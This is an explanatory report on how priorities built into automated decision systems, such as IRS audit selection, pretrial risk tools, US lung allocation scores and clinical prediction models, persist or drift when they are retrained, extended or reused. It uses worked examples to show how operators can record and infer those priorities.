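# How deployed automated decision systems keep or change their priorities when they are retrained, extended and reused

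## What a decision system's priorities are and how they can change

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or helps an official make one, such as whether to hold a defendant before trial, audit a tax return, investigate a benefit claim or grant a loan. Some of these systems apply written rules. Others use a statistical model, which finds patterns in old cases to predict something about a new one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains which federal systems must follow the country's rules on automated decisions. It covers both rule-based and statistical systems, including those that only give a score to an officer who then decides.

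Every automated decision system puts some goals ahead of others. A tax authority with too few auditors can pursue the largest sums, pursue the surest cases, or spread its audits evenly across incomes, but it can't fully do all three. A system's *priority* is how much of one goal it gives up to get more of another, as its design and decisions show. Operators keep changing their systems for years after launch, and it is not obvious whether the original priorities survive.

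### From a record to a decision

Over 60% of people in the United States live in places that use risk assessment tools for defendants awaiting trial. A model uses the court's records to produce a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss the court date or commit a new crime. The tool's makers set *cut-points*, the scores at which a case moves from one risk level or decision to another. The judge sees the resulting level or recommendation and decides what to do with the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the judge's options as release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, or detention.

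Liu and colleagues want researchers to study this whole chain, from prediction to decision to outcome, because an accurate prediction may not change the outcome. They mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes. The caseworkers mostly ignored it, so the tool's priorities affected few jobseekers.

### Where a priority can sit

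The *target label*, the recorded outcome that designers train a model to predict, is probably the most important place to look for a system's priorities. According to the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, officials in older policy-making could debate many criteria and weigh each one, but with a predictive model they have to express all their goals through the choice of target.

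US tax audits show how much a system's target can affect who it selects. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, yet *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The main audit programme for these claimants targets overclaimed credits. In a simulation that targeted all underreported tax instead, without changing any fairness setting, Black claimants' audit rate fell below that of other claimants.

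The form of a label can change a system's priorities even when its subject stays the same. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, trained models on IRS audits of randomly selected taxpayers and used each to pick the top 0.644% of returns, about 1.1 million. One model predicted whether a return understated tax by more than $200. Auditing the returns it picked would have raised about $3 billion, and only 3.5% of those audits would have found nothing substantial. A second model of the same type predicted the amount understated. Auditing its picks would have raised about $10 billion, with 23% of audits finding nothing substantial. The first model selected no one from the top-earning fifth, while the second disproportionately selected high earners.

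The training procedure minimises a quantity usually called the loss. *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (Champion, 2025) describes the loss as a statement of costs and benefits, such as how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Designers can add a second, weighted goal to the loss, or leave the loss unchanged and impose a constraint, such as requiring two groups' selection rates to stay close.

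A constraint imposed during training may do little in practice, or have an unexpected effect. When Black and colleagues required equal audit rates across income groups during training, the actual rates were still unequal, because the constraint applied to the model's predictions for everyone, but the agency could afford to audit only the small fraction ranked highest. Requiring the model to find the same share of cheats in every income group cut revenue from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion.

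A system's priorities also lie in its cut-points and in the limits on staff and money that determine them. Audits of the highest earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. Black and colleagues kept the same models but replaced the cap on the number of audits with a $125 million cap on spending. The model that predicted amounts now raised less ($2.2 billion) than the one that predicted probabilities ($3.7 billion). When the researchers ranked returns by yield per dollar of audit cost, the audits fell almost entirely on people with lower incomes.

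The last two places lie outside the model. If the list of possible recommendations leaves out supervised release, the tool can't recommend it over detention, however good the score is. The rules for human override determine whether the tool's recommendation or the official's decision stands when they differ, and whether the official must do anything extra to overrule the tool, such as write a justification.

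### Stated, built-in and resulting priorities

An operator's *stated* priorities are those in its policy documents and public claims. *Built-in* priorities sit in the places just listed. *Resulting* priorities are those evident in the decisions made once officials use the system on real people. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel similarly distinguishes intended, embodied and realised values, but for him a design embodies a value only if its designers aimed at that value and proper use of the design serves it. A built-in priority can be unintentional, as when an engineer picks a label because the data are handy.

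The three can differ, and it may be hard to tell which one was the priority. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses an algorithm that a healthcare system used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers trained it to predict healthcare costs, and it underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, since they cost less than equally sick patients of other races. The operator may have wanted to find the patients with the most need and picked a bad proxy, which is the usual account, or it may have wanted to cut costs, in which case the label matched its goal. The design alone fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires a record of what the operator wanted.

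### A benefits agency with 1,000 checks

In an invented example, a benefits agency has 10,000 files, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, and enough staff to check 1,000 for overpayments. Its model accurately estimates, for both groups, how likely each file is to contain an overpayment and how much a check would recover.

| Files | Number | Chance of overpayment | Sum if found | Expected recovery per file |
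|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high | 600 | 60% | €1,000 | €600 |
| Group B, high | 400 | 25% | €2,000 | €500 |
| Group A, middle | 400 | 50% | €700 | €350 |
| Group A, rest | 7,000 | about 3% | small | under €100 |
| Group B, rest | 1,600 | about 9% | small | under €100 |

*Efficiency* means getting as much of the operator's main result, here money, as possible from limited resources. An agency that cares only about efficiency checks the 600 high files from group A and the 400 from group B, and expects to recover €560,000. But three in four of the group B checks find nothing, so 300 people in the smaller group are investigated needlessly.

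Suppose the agency allows at most 150 needless checks on group B. It can then check only 200 of that group's files, and it fills the other 200 places from group A's middle files. It recovers €30,000 less, or €200 for each needless check that group B is spared. That €200 is the *implied weight* on the goal of limiting these checks. A third agency might rank files by the chance of an overpayment, ignoring the amount, and would then check no group B files.

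| | Highest expected recovery | At most 150 needless checks on B | Highest chance of overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files checked, A / B | 600 / 400 | 800 / 200 | 1,000 / 0 |
| Expected recovery | €560,000 | €530,000 | €500,000 |
| Needless checks, A / B | 240 / 300 | 340 / 150 | 440 / 0 |
| Share of group checked, A / B | 7.5% / 20% | 10% / 10% | 12.5% / 0% |
| Share of overpayments found, A / B | 45% / 40% | 57.5% / 20% | 70% / 0% |

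The last row assumes that 800 files in group A and 250 in group B hold an overpayment.

A *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups in some stated measure, and much depends on which measure one states. Three of them matter most for judging these systems:

- *Equal selection rates*: the agency checks the same share of each group.
- *Equal true-positive rates*: of the files that do hold an overpayment, the agency checks the same share in each group.
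- *Equal calibration*: among files with the same score, the same share turns out to hold an overpayment in each group.

The limit on needless checks closes the selection gap from 12.5 percentage points to zero but widens the true-positive gap from 5 points to 37.5. Either figure alone would give a very partial view of what the agency had done. The scores stay calibrated throughout, but the agency no longer treats equal scores equally. It leaves group B files worth €500 unopened while it checks group A files worth €350.

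Some of this conflict follows from arithmetic. In any group, the share of files checked multiplied by the share of checks that find an overpayment must equal the share of files with an overpayment multiplied by the share of overpayments found. Both products give the share of files in which the agency finds an overpayment. Suppose overpayments occur in 10% of group A and 12.5% of group B. If the agency checks 10% of each group and finds half of each group's overpayments, 50% of its checks succeed in group A and 62.5% in group B. The agency can equalise any two of the share checked, the share of checks that succeed and the share of overpayments found, but not all three unless it finds no overpayments at all.

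Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give a related formula, which they credit to Alexandra Chouldechova:

FPR = R/(1 − R) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

R is the share of the group with the outcome, PPV the share of flagged cases that are true, FNR the share of true cases missed, and FPR the share of innocent cases flagged. If half of the checks in each group find an overpayment, and the agency misses half of the overpayments in each group, it must check about 5.6% of group A's innocent files and 7.1% of group B's. Champion states more generally that when outcome rates differ between groups, no system can equalise selection rates, both error rates and calibration all at once, except in degenerate cases.

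A system can satisfy some fairness measures together, even though results known as "impossibility theorems" show that it generally cannot satisfy all of them. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined six common measures, including equal selection rates and equal true-positive rates. They found twelve combinations that a system can satisfy and to which no other measure can be added. Seven contain two measures and five contain three. An operator can choose among these combinations, and that choice is one of the system's priorities.

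### Retraining, extension and reuse

*Retraining* means refitting or recalibrating a model on newer data for the same stated purpose. *Extension* means changing a running system's inputs, outputs, cut-points, population or powers. *Reuse* means using an existing model or score for a purpose it was not built for, or building a new system on it. The benefits agency retrains its model if it refits it on last year's checks. It extends the system if it starts to suspend payments automatically above some score. If it sells the score to a lender, the lender reuses it.

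The Government of Canada makes roughly the same distinction legally, in its directive on automated decision-making. A department must bring an older system under the directive as if it were new when it upgrades the system's analytical functions, changes the population of clients it affects, or uses it to deliver a related or different service. Retraining that does not significantly affect how the system works does not trigger this duty, nor does a security patch. This seems a sensible way to save paperwork, but it assumes that someone can tell whether retraining has had a significant effect.

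### Two expectations

One might expect a system's first priorities to persist. Agencies usually retrain on the label they already have, because that is the outcome their staff record. The data come from cases that earlier versions selected, so those versions' decisions can affect the training of later ones. Officials also build forms, targets and habits around the first version. Champion cites a precedent from Winsberg's work on climate modelling, which holds that current models rely on past modelling choices and that nobody can now isolate the values behind those choices. Champion thinks methods for optimising fairness are not yet so entrenched, which suggests that if priorities do persist, they may do so more strongly as a system ages.

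The rival expectation is *priority drift*, a change in a system's priorities over time, whether or not anyone intended it. Each change meets an immediate need, such as a backlog or a budget cut, and nobody checks it against the original aims. Black and colleagues report something like this at the IRS. Between 2010 and 2016, budget cuts halved the overall audit rate, from 1% to 0.5%, but the rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell more steeply, from about 8% to 2.2%. Over roughly the same years, the agency lost a larger share of its in-person examiners than of those who work by mail, and it uses in-person audits more for high earners. One can read this as drift in resulting priorities without any new model or announced change of aim. The problem may be worse in systems that keep learning while in use. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that these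 systems are more prone to unintended consequences than traditional ones and harder to control.

Both expectations could be right about different parts of one system, because a label might stay the same for twenty years while the cut-points change with every budget.

Telling them apart takes more than watching a fairness gap. *Fairness drift*, a change in a fairness gap after deployment, can happen with no change in priorities. If a simpler claim form cuts group B's high files from 400 to 200, the agency that cares only about recovery still ranks files by expected recovery. It takes the 600 high files from group A and the 200 from group B, then fills the remaining places with 200 middle files from group A. It now checks 10% of each group, so the selection gap has vanished, and it has picked the same mix of files as if it had adopted the limit on needless checks.

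The agency's priorities can also change without affecting any fairness measure. If it did adopt the limit that year, it would select the same 1,000 files. Its selections would differ only later, when group B again had many high files.

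## Recording the starting priorities so that a later change can be seen

When an operator retrains or edits a system, the new version usually overwrites the old one. A *launch record* is what the operator saves on the day a system goes live, so that someone can compare later versions with the first. Most of the record is easy to save, and some of it can't be recreated later.

### What to save at launch

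| What to save | What is hard or impossible to recover without it |
|---|---|
| The target label, with its exact definition, threshold and time window | Whether a later model predicts the same thing. "Overpayment" might mean any error, or only one above €200 that staff confirmed within a year |
| The training code, and the dates and source of the training data | Whether a difference comes from new data or new code |
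| Constraints and weights used in training, including any that had no effect at launch | Goals that the designers imposed. A constraint that changed nothing at first leaves no trace in the model |
| Cut-points, and how many cases staff could handle | Which scores led to which decisions, and whether policy or a staff shortage set the line |
| Override rules, and each override with its reason | Whether the tool or the official determined the outcome |
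| Results by group, case by case | The fairness gaps at the start, if the operator later deletes group data or merges categories |
| A runnable copy of the model, with its software versions and some test cases | How the first version would treat a new case |

The runnable copy of the frozen model is probably the most useful item, since the operator can run it on new cases beside the current version. The record also needs a dated statement of aims, as the case of the healthcare algorithm showed. The operator should also keep the scores of the people it did not select, because any later attempt to work out the system's priorities depends on comparing those people with the ones it selected.

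### Two scores for donor lungs

The US system for allocating donor lungs shows how detailed a record of starting priorities has to be. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's rules for sharing organs, publishes its weights and formulas.

Before 2005, lungs went to whoever had waited longest, and nearly 30% of candidates died before a transplant, according to *Lung Transplantation in a New Era in the Field of Cystic Fibrosis*. The Lung Allocation Score of 2005 replaced waiting time with two predictions, which OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Allocation Score* explains. One was how long the candidate would survive over the next year without a transplant. The other was how long they would survive in the first year after one. The score combined them like this, before rescaling to run from 0 to 100:

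raw score = expected days after a transplant − 2 × expected days without one

The days a candidate was expected to survive without a transplant counted twice, because they reduced the benefit of operating and also made the case less urgent. One fewer day of expected survival on the waiting list therefore raised a candidate's priority as much as two more days after surgery.

OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* describes how a computer first sorted candidates into groups, such as those within 250 nautical miles who had the donor's exact blood type, and used the score only to order people within each group. The groups also reflected priorities, but these had no published weight.

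On 9 March 2023 OPTN dropped the groups and gave every candidate a single composite score out of 100. In this score a *rating scale* converts each fact about the candidate into a number from 0 to 1, and the weight is the most points that the fact can add. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the weights before and after a later amendment:

| Component | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
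|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant, over one year) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after a transplant, over five years | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when registered | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Even when a system's weights are published, an analyst can save the wrong document as the starting record. Valapour et al. simulated the effects of different weights while OPTN was designing the composite score, and they gave "patient access", which covers children and past donors, 20% of the total. The score that OPTN adopted gives it 25%. An analyst who used the modelling paper as the starting record would later conclude, wrongly, that OPTN had raised the weight after adopting the score.

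### Which priorities survived

Both survival measures outlived the 2005 score, and they made up half of the 2023 one. The trade-off between them changed. The two now have equal weights, but this is a little misleading because the urgency scale is curved:

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − days/365) − 1) / 24

Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line, reaching 25 at 1,826 days. For a candidate very close to death, one fewer expected day of life on the waiting list adds as many points as about 17 more days after a transplant. For a candidate likely to survive the year, it adds only as many points as two-thirds of a day more after a transplant. Under the 2005 score, it was worth two days after a transplant for every candidate. The new score therefore seems to give urgency more weight than the old one did among the sickest candidates and less among the healthiest, although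 days counted over five years aren't strictly comparable with days counted over one.

OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reported that, after a year, removals from the waiting list for death or severe illness had fallen from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found no change in survival six months after surgery. These figures are consistent with a system that still gives urgency high priority. But surgeons were also transplanting more lungs, which would probably have reduced deaths under the old priorities too.

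The composite score replaced the priority for an exact blood type match with a few points. Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs are compatible with every patient. The old groups put exact matches first, which kept many type O lungs for type O patients. In the first three months of the new score, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, total lung transplants rose by 15.9%, but transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276. In July 2023 OPTN learned that it had not foreseen this because the simulations it had used to design the score did not screen out incompatible blood types.

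Estimates of the harm vary with the baseline. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that OPTN put the loss at about 35 transplants, while a University of Colorado team calculated 138. If type O transplants had grown at the same rate as the total, there would have been about 357 in those three months, or 81 more than took place. A sound forecast for each blood type, saved at launch, would have greatly reduced this disagreement.

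On 27 September 2023, OPTN amended the score by changing the rating scale for blood type while keeping its 5% weight. A scale can have a large effect. Under the height scale, a candidate whose height ruled out half of all donors received less than half a point out of 5. About half of donors are also incompatible with type O patients, but the amended blood type scale gave those patients all 5 points. Comparing the amended score with a launch record that held only the table of weights would not have revealed this change.

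OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reported 11.6% more lung-only transplants for type O patients over the next three months. It is less clear whether the amendment restored the old priority. OPTN (2025) noted that about 14.5% of type O lungs were still going to patients with other blood types. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha points out that nobody has published an analysis comparing the combined blood type changes with the system before 2023. Comparing each amendment only with the version just before it is a common way to lose sight of the original priority.

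### A weight that understates the change

The next amendment concerned distance. The organisations that place donor organs are supposed to offer them in ranked order, but in 2024 they placed about 15% of lungs out of order. Some officials blamed the longer lists of distant hospitals that the composite score produced. Twelve members of OPTN's lung committee recommended leaving the weights alone while they monitored the problem, but the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on closeness from 10% to 15% (OPTN, 2025).

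The other weights fell but kept the same ratios to one another. The trade-off between distance and everything else changed much more than the increase from 10% to 15% alone would have caused, because OPTN also replaced the rating scale. Under the old formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.25 points less than one 400 nautical miles away, compared with 9 points less under the new formula.

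To convert this into expected survival, suppose two candidates differ only in distance and urgency, and the one 400 miles away is expected to survive the whole year without a transplant. The one 1,000 miles away used to rank equally if expected to survive about 275 days, but now does so only if expected to survive about 102 days.

Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the effect on real candidates. The trade magazine RT reports that 23.9% of those ranked in the top ten under the previous rules dropped out of it under the new ones, and that candidates who are hard to match, such as those with blood type O, lost the most priority. The amendment took effect in May 2026 and expires after twelve months unless the Board makes it permanent.

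OPTN's plan for monitoring the amendment is close to a good launch record. It compares transplants, deaths and out-of-order placements across age groups, blood types, heights and regions in five periods. One period, from August 2025 to May 2026, began without a change to the weights. It covers the months when officials drew attention to out-of-order placements, which then fell sharply. Without that period, an analyst might credit the new weights with an improvement that started before them.

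### Inferring weights that nobody published

Most operators don't publish weights like these, so anyone studying one system or many has to infer them from decisions. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) did this for the grouped lung rules in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*. They fitted a statistical model that gives each attribute a weight to the ranked lists of candidates for each available lung. This let them approximate the grouped rules with a single score.

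A ranking alone doesn't explain why one group comes out ahead. Its members may gain more from the help, or the policy may put more value on their gains. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method to separate the two. They use machine learning to estimate how much each household gains on each outcome, and then look for the weights that reconcile those gains with the ranking. In simplified form, the value of helping a household is:

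welfare weight × (weight on outcome 1 × gain in outcome 1 + weight on outcome 2 × gain in outcome 2 + …)

The *welfare weight* is how much the policy values a given gain to that household compared with the same gain to another.

They tried the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. PROGRESA ranked indigenous households higher than others, but the ranking implied a *lower* welfare weight on them because they also gained much more from the programme. If PROGRESA had valued everyone's gains equally, it would have ranked indigenous households higher still. For example, suppose one group gains twice as much as another, but the ranking treats helping it as worth only 1.5 times as much. Its welfare weight is then 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75 times the other group's.

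Björkegren and colleagues recover a set of values consistent with the decisions, which doesn't show that Mexican officials cared less about indigenous families. The officials may not have known who would gain most when they wrote the rules. The recovered values could also change if the analysis included another outcome on which the households' gains looked different.

### Working out a weight of €60

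Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example checks each group's files from highest to lowest expected recovery until its staff run out of time. The last group A file it checks has an expected recovery of €300, and the last group B file €360. Moving a few checks from group A to group B would recover almost €60 more per check. The agency doesn't move them, so it acts as if each check on group B cost €60 more than one on group A.

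That €60 is per check. If three in four checks on such group B files find nothing, the agency gives up €80 for each needless check it spares the group (€60 ÷ 0.75). Under the limit of 150 needless checks in the earlier example, it gave up €200 for each needless check spared.

The agency then retrains its model, and the last file checked in each group is now at €310, so the implied weight is zero, though nobody edited it. Perhaps the €60 came from a penalty in the original training script that a new contractor left out when refitting the model. Someone could find this out in an afternoon if the launch record included the old script.

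The calculation relies on a standard result, which *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses as its starting point. An operator that only minimises its own costs accepts people from every group down to the same break-even probability. For a lender that gains €1 from a repaid loan and loses €4 on a default, this is an 80% chance of repayment, whatever the mix of applicants. If the lender accepts one group down to 75%, including applicants at that threshold has an expected cost of €0.25 per loan.

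The trade-off can change even if the fairness weight stays the same. Valdrighi and colleagues show that lending decisions can alter who qualifies later, so a weight chosen on old data may turn out worse for both the lender and the applicants than a higher one. The launch record should therefore describe the population for which the operator chose the weight.

### Where the inference goes wrong

Analysts often have only averages, and these can mislead badly. The version of the agency that cared only about money picked the 1,000 most valuable files, and expected an average of €600 from group A checks and €500 from group B checks. Someone comparing those averages might wrongly conclude that it was giving up €100 per check in order to investigate group B.

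Even the marginal files may give only a range of possible weights. If the best unchecked file is worth €295 in group A and €350 in group B, the agency's decisions are consistent with any weight from €50 to €65.

The recovery estimates also have to be calibrated within each group. If the model overstated group B's recoveries by €60, the last group B file was really worth €300, and the weight was zero all along. A refit that corrected the error would then make it look as if the system had lost a priority.

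The reverse error is also possible. If the agency applies one cut-point of €300 to both groups, and the model understates group B's recoveries by €60, the last group B file it checks is really worth €360. The agency then passes over group B files worth more than €300, though nobody chose this. To distinguish these cases, an analyst needs the actual results of checks near the cut-point, and preferably some checks on randomly chosen files, because the agency otherwise never learns what was in the files it doesn't check.

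Staffing also affects the two figures. With more staff, the agency would go further down both lists, and the figures might fall to €200 and €260 with no change in the weight. But if each group has its own office, the €60 difference may exist only because group B's office is short of staff.

Several sets of goals can fit the same decisions even when the data are good. The agency may be paying €80 to avoid each needless check on group B, or that group's files may simply take €60 more of staff time. One can tell these explanations apart by looking at group B files where half of the checks succeed. If the agency is avoiding needless checks, the extra cost should shrink to €40 there, and the least valuable file it still checks should be worth about €340. If the reason is staff time, that file should still be worth €360. Each further goal that might explain the gap needs another such comparison,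 and a small agency may not have enough files near the cutoff to make it.

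## Checking what retraining does to priorities that nobody edits

Suppose the benefits agency refits its model every January with the same script, target label and number of staff. Even if nobody edits a priority, the refit can change whom the agency investigates, because the agency's earlier decisions determined part of the new training data.

### How old decisions get into new data

The agency has results only for the files it checked. It checked none from group B when it used the version that ranked files by the chance of an overpayment. If that version is refitted on last year's checks, it must score group B using patterns from group A.

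The errors that survive this process are mostly scores that are too low. When the model overrates some kind of file, staff check those files and find little, and the next refit lowers the scores. Staff never open the kinds of file it underrates, so nothing corrects those scores. At a benefits agency, this lets some overpayments go unnoticed. At a lender, the same error denies loans to people who would have repaid, without the lender ever finding out.

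*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on feedback loops. Decisions can limit what data is collected, since employers learn about the skills of only the people they hire, and police record crime only where they patrol. Decisions can also affect who applies next time, what those people are like, what their records show, and the outcome itself. For example, a lender that charges a risky applicant more interest makes a default more likely, and the next retraining counts that default as evidence about similar applicants. Pagan and colleagues found that loops can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it, so an operator can't assume which will happen.

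Decisions can make a model less fair even when the population stays the same. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, simulate a loan market with two groups of applicants, in which a model uses income to predict who will own a home. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance of owning a home without a loan and about an 81% chance with one, and lenders approve 30% of them. The model predicts that none of them will own a home, which is correct for 55% of them in both groups. If lenders then raise approvals to 90% for low-income applicants in the poorer group, the same prediction is correct for only 24% of those applicants. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend predicting what would happen without the loan, so that the lender's decisions can't alter the target.

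The model's selection rates don't change in that example, but they can in others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) covers the case where an outcome becomes more common in one group while the people who have it look the same as before. If the share of true cases in a group rises from a tenth to a fifth, a model that flags 60% of true cases and 10% of everyone else will go from flagging 15% of the group to flagging 20%, while its true-positive rate stays at 60%.

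### A small lead that grows with each refit

People whom a system serves badly may stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed that this can turn a fair model into an unfair one, even though the operator minimises the same average loss every time. In their model, each group changes in size like this:

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

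The share of a group's members who stay falls as the group's loss rises. A slightly larger group counts for slightly more in the average, so refitting shifts the model slightly towards it. The group's loss then falls, more of its members stay, and it counts for even more in the next refit.

One of their examples can be applied to an invented website that explains benefit rules at a single reading level for all users. Group A does best at level 4 and group B at level 6. Each retraining sets the level to the average of the current users' best levels, which minimizes the average squared miss, where a miss is the gap between the set level and a user's best level. The share of a group that stays is e^(−miss²), so 37% stay if the level is one step off. Each round, 1,000 newcomers arrive from each group. If the groups were the same size, the level would be 5 and both would do equally well, but here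 group A starts slightly larger.

| Refits | Users in A | Users in B | Level | Share of A who stay | Share of B who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 4.94 | 42% | 32% |
| 10 | 1,911 | 1,368 | 4.83 | 50% | 26% |
| 20 | 2,731 | 1,187 | 4.61 | 69% | 14% |
| 30 | 5,561 | 1,070 | 4.32 | 90% | 6% |

By the end, almost everyone in group B is a newcomer who is about to leave. The average squared miss over all users has fallen from 1.00 to 0.54, so an operator who watches only that number sees steady improvement. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) explains that the average improves because the badly served group shrinks and so counts for less in it.

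The built-in priority, the lowest average miss, stays the same throughout, but the resulting priority has moved a long way towards group A. Refitting causes this shift. If the operator had fixed the level at 5, both groups would have lost the same share of users each round, and group A's lead of 200 would have fallen to 74 and then 27.

The process doesn't always run away. Hashimoto and colleagues give a condition under which an even split between groups is unstable:

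conflict between groups > number of groups × share who leave ÷ sensitivity of staying to loss

The conflict term measures how much a small change in the mix of users can raise a group's loss through the refit. In the reading-level example it is 4, which exceeds the right-hand side of 2 × 0.63 ÷ 0.37, or about 3.4, so the lead grows by roughly a tenth with each early refit. If people leave more readily, so that only 14% stay when the level is one step off, the right-hand side rises to about 6.4 and a small lead shrinks by a third with each refit. The lead shrinks because newcomers, who arrive evenly, now make up most of the users.

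Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with high accuracy for two equal groups. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 refits. When they trained for the worst-served part of the data instead of the average, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

They then tested text autocompletion with 1,000 responses from paid online workers, who retyped tweets and said whether they would keep using the system. Among those typing tweets in African-American English, the share who would stay was 0.70 under average-loss training and 0.85 under the alternative. The researchers simulated the later rounds from these answers, so nobody left a real service. They warn that their method is unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

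### Why a fairness constraint may not stop it

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied operators that impose a fairness constraint at every refit. Their main result requires that a group gets more favourable decisions as its share of users rises, and that the other group gets less favourable ones. Starting from a nearly empty system, once a group's share begins to rise it keeps rising. If the groups' characteristics stay fixed, the shares settle at:

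share of A ÷ share of B = (newcomers in A ÷ newcomers in B) × (rate at which B leaves ÷ rate at which A leaves)

If equal numbers of people join groups A and B each round, but 10% of A and 20% of B leave, group A ends up twice as large as group B.

Requiring equal selection rates or equal false-positive rates does not prevent this when people leave because of errors. The refit still favours the larger group, and the smaller group still has the higher error rate. Requiring equal loss in the two groups keeps each group's share in line with its share of newcomers. In general, the constraint has to equalise whatever makes people leave. At the benefits agency, limiting needless checks would keep group B's members claiming only if those checks are what put them off.

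Zhang and colleagues assume a single score for each person and a constant flow of newcomers. Their experiments simulated departures using synthetic data and an income dataset. The argument also depends on people being able to leave, and a defendant awaiting trial can't opt out of a risk assessment. Selective outcomes still matter there, because a court sees who misses a hearing only among the people it released.

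### Ten years of surgical records

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of retraining and fairness gaps covered here, with 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The researchers trained models on 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They followed the models quarterly from 2014 to 2023, both with and without updates. The models did not use race as an input.

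A detector triggered an update when calibration got worse in the whole population. The updating procedure then took a window of recent cases and chose the mildest adequate correction to the model's scores. It recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. These updates affected overall performance more than they affected fairness gaps, and their effect on the gaps was inconsistent:

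| Gap | Model | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women and men | Readmission | Widened | Returned to near its first size |
| Accuracy, women and men | Mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy, women and men | Pneumonia | Widened | No detectable difference |
| Accuracy, Black and White patients | Pneumonia | Widened | Still widened, though both groups' accuracy improved |
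| Accuracy, Black and White patients | Readmission | Stable | Stable |
| Calibration, women and men | Pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and wider than without updates in later years |

In the last row, the gap narrowed without updates only because predictions for men got worse. Updating improved predictions for men more than for women, so the gap remained. Davis and colleagues think this happened because men accounted for 1,580,989 of the cases and women for only 158,677. The version without updates seems no fairer in any useful sense, since it gave men worse predictions without helping any women.

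At launch, the readmission model found 69% of the patients who would be readmitted. That share rose over the years when the model was not updated, but ended up below 69% when it was, even though overall accuracy recovered to its initial level or better. In effect, the updated model missed more of these patients in return for fewer false alarms, although nobody had chosen that trade.

Recalibration can do this even when the model learns no new patterns. The simplest corrections shift or stretch everyone's score together, so patients keep their order. But if every score falls slightly while the cut-point for readmission stays at 8.8%, some patients drop below it, as they would if someone had raised the cut-point.

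### Which cases to train on

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared four ways to retrain. They used four datasets on type 1 diabetes with 496 participants under 20 and about 11,300 weekly observations. The models predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. The researchers split each dataset into six batches by date, then retrained on all past batches, on the latest batch alone, on a random subset of past cases, or not at all. The table gives the average gap in true-positive rates, in percentage points:

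| Groups compared | No retraining | Latest batch | Random subset | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on the latest batch alone consistently amplifies disparities. Their figures support this for age, education and income when that method is compared with the two that use older data. For sex, however, training on the latest batch alone gave the smallest gap. Each dataset had only 99 to 181 participants, spread over six batches, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

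The random subset was about as large as a single batch, yet it did roughly as well as all the past data, both on these gaps and on ranking high-risk weeks above low-risk ones. The problem with the latest batch therefore seems to be its short time span more than its small size.

Averages also hide changes for individuals. Up to 7% of predictions flipped from one retraining to the next. Unstable predictions affected 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and were somewhat more common in poorer households. If a flip changes a decision, people whose circumstances haven't changed can be treated differently from one year to the next, even while every group figure looks steady.

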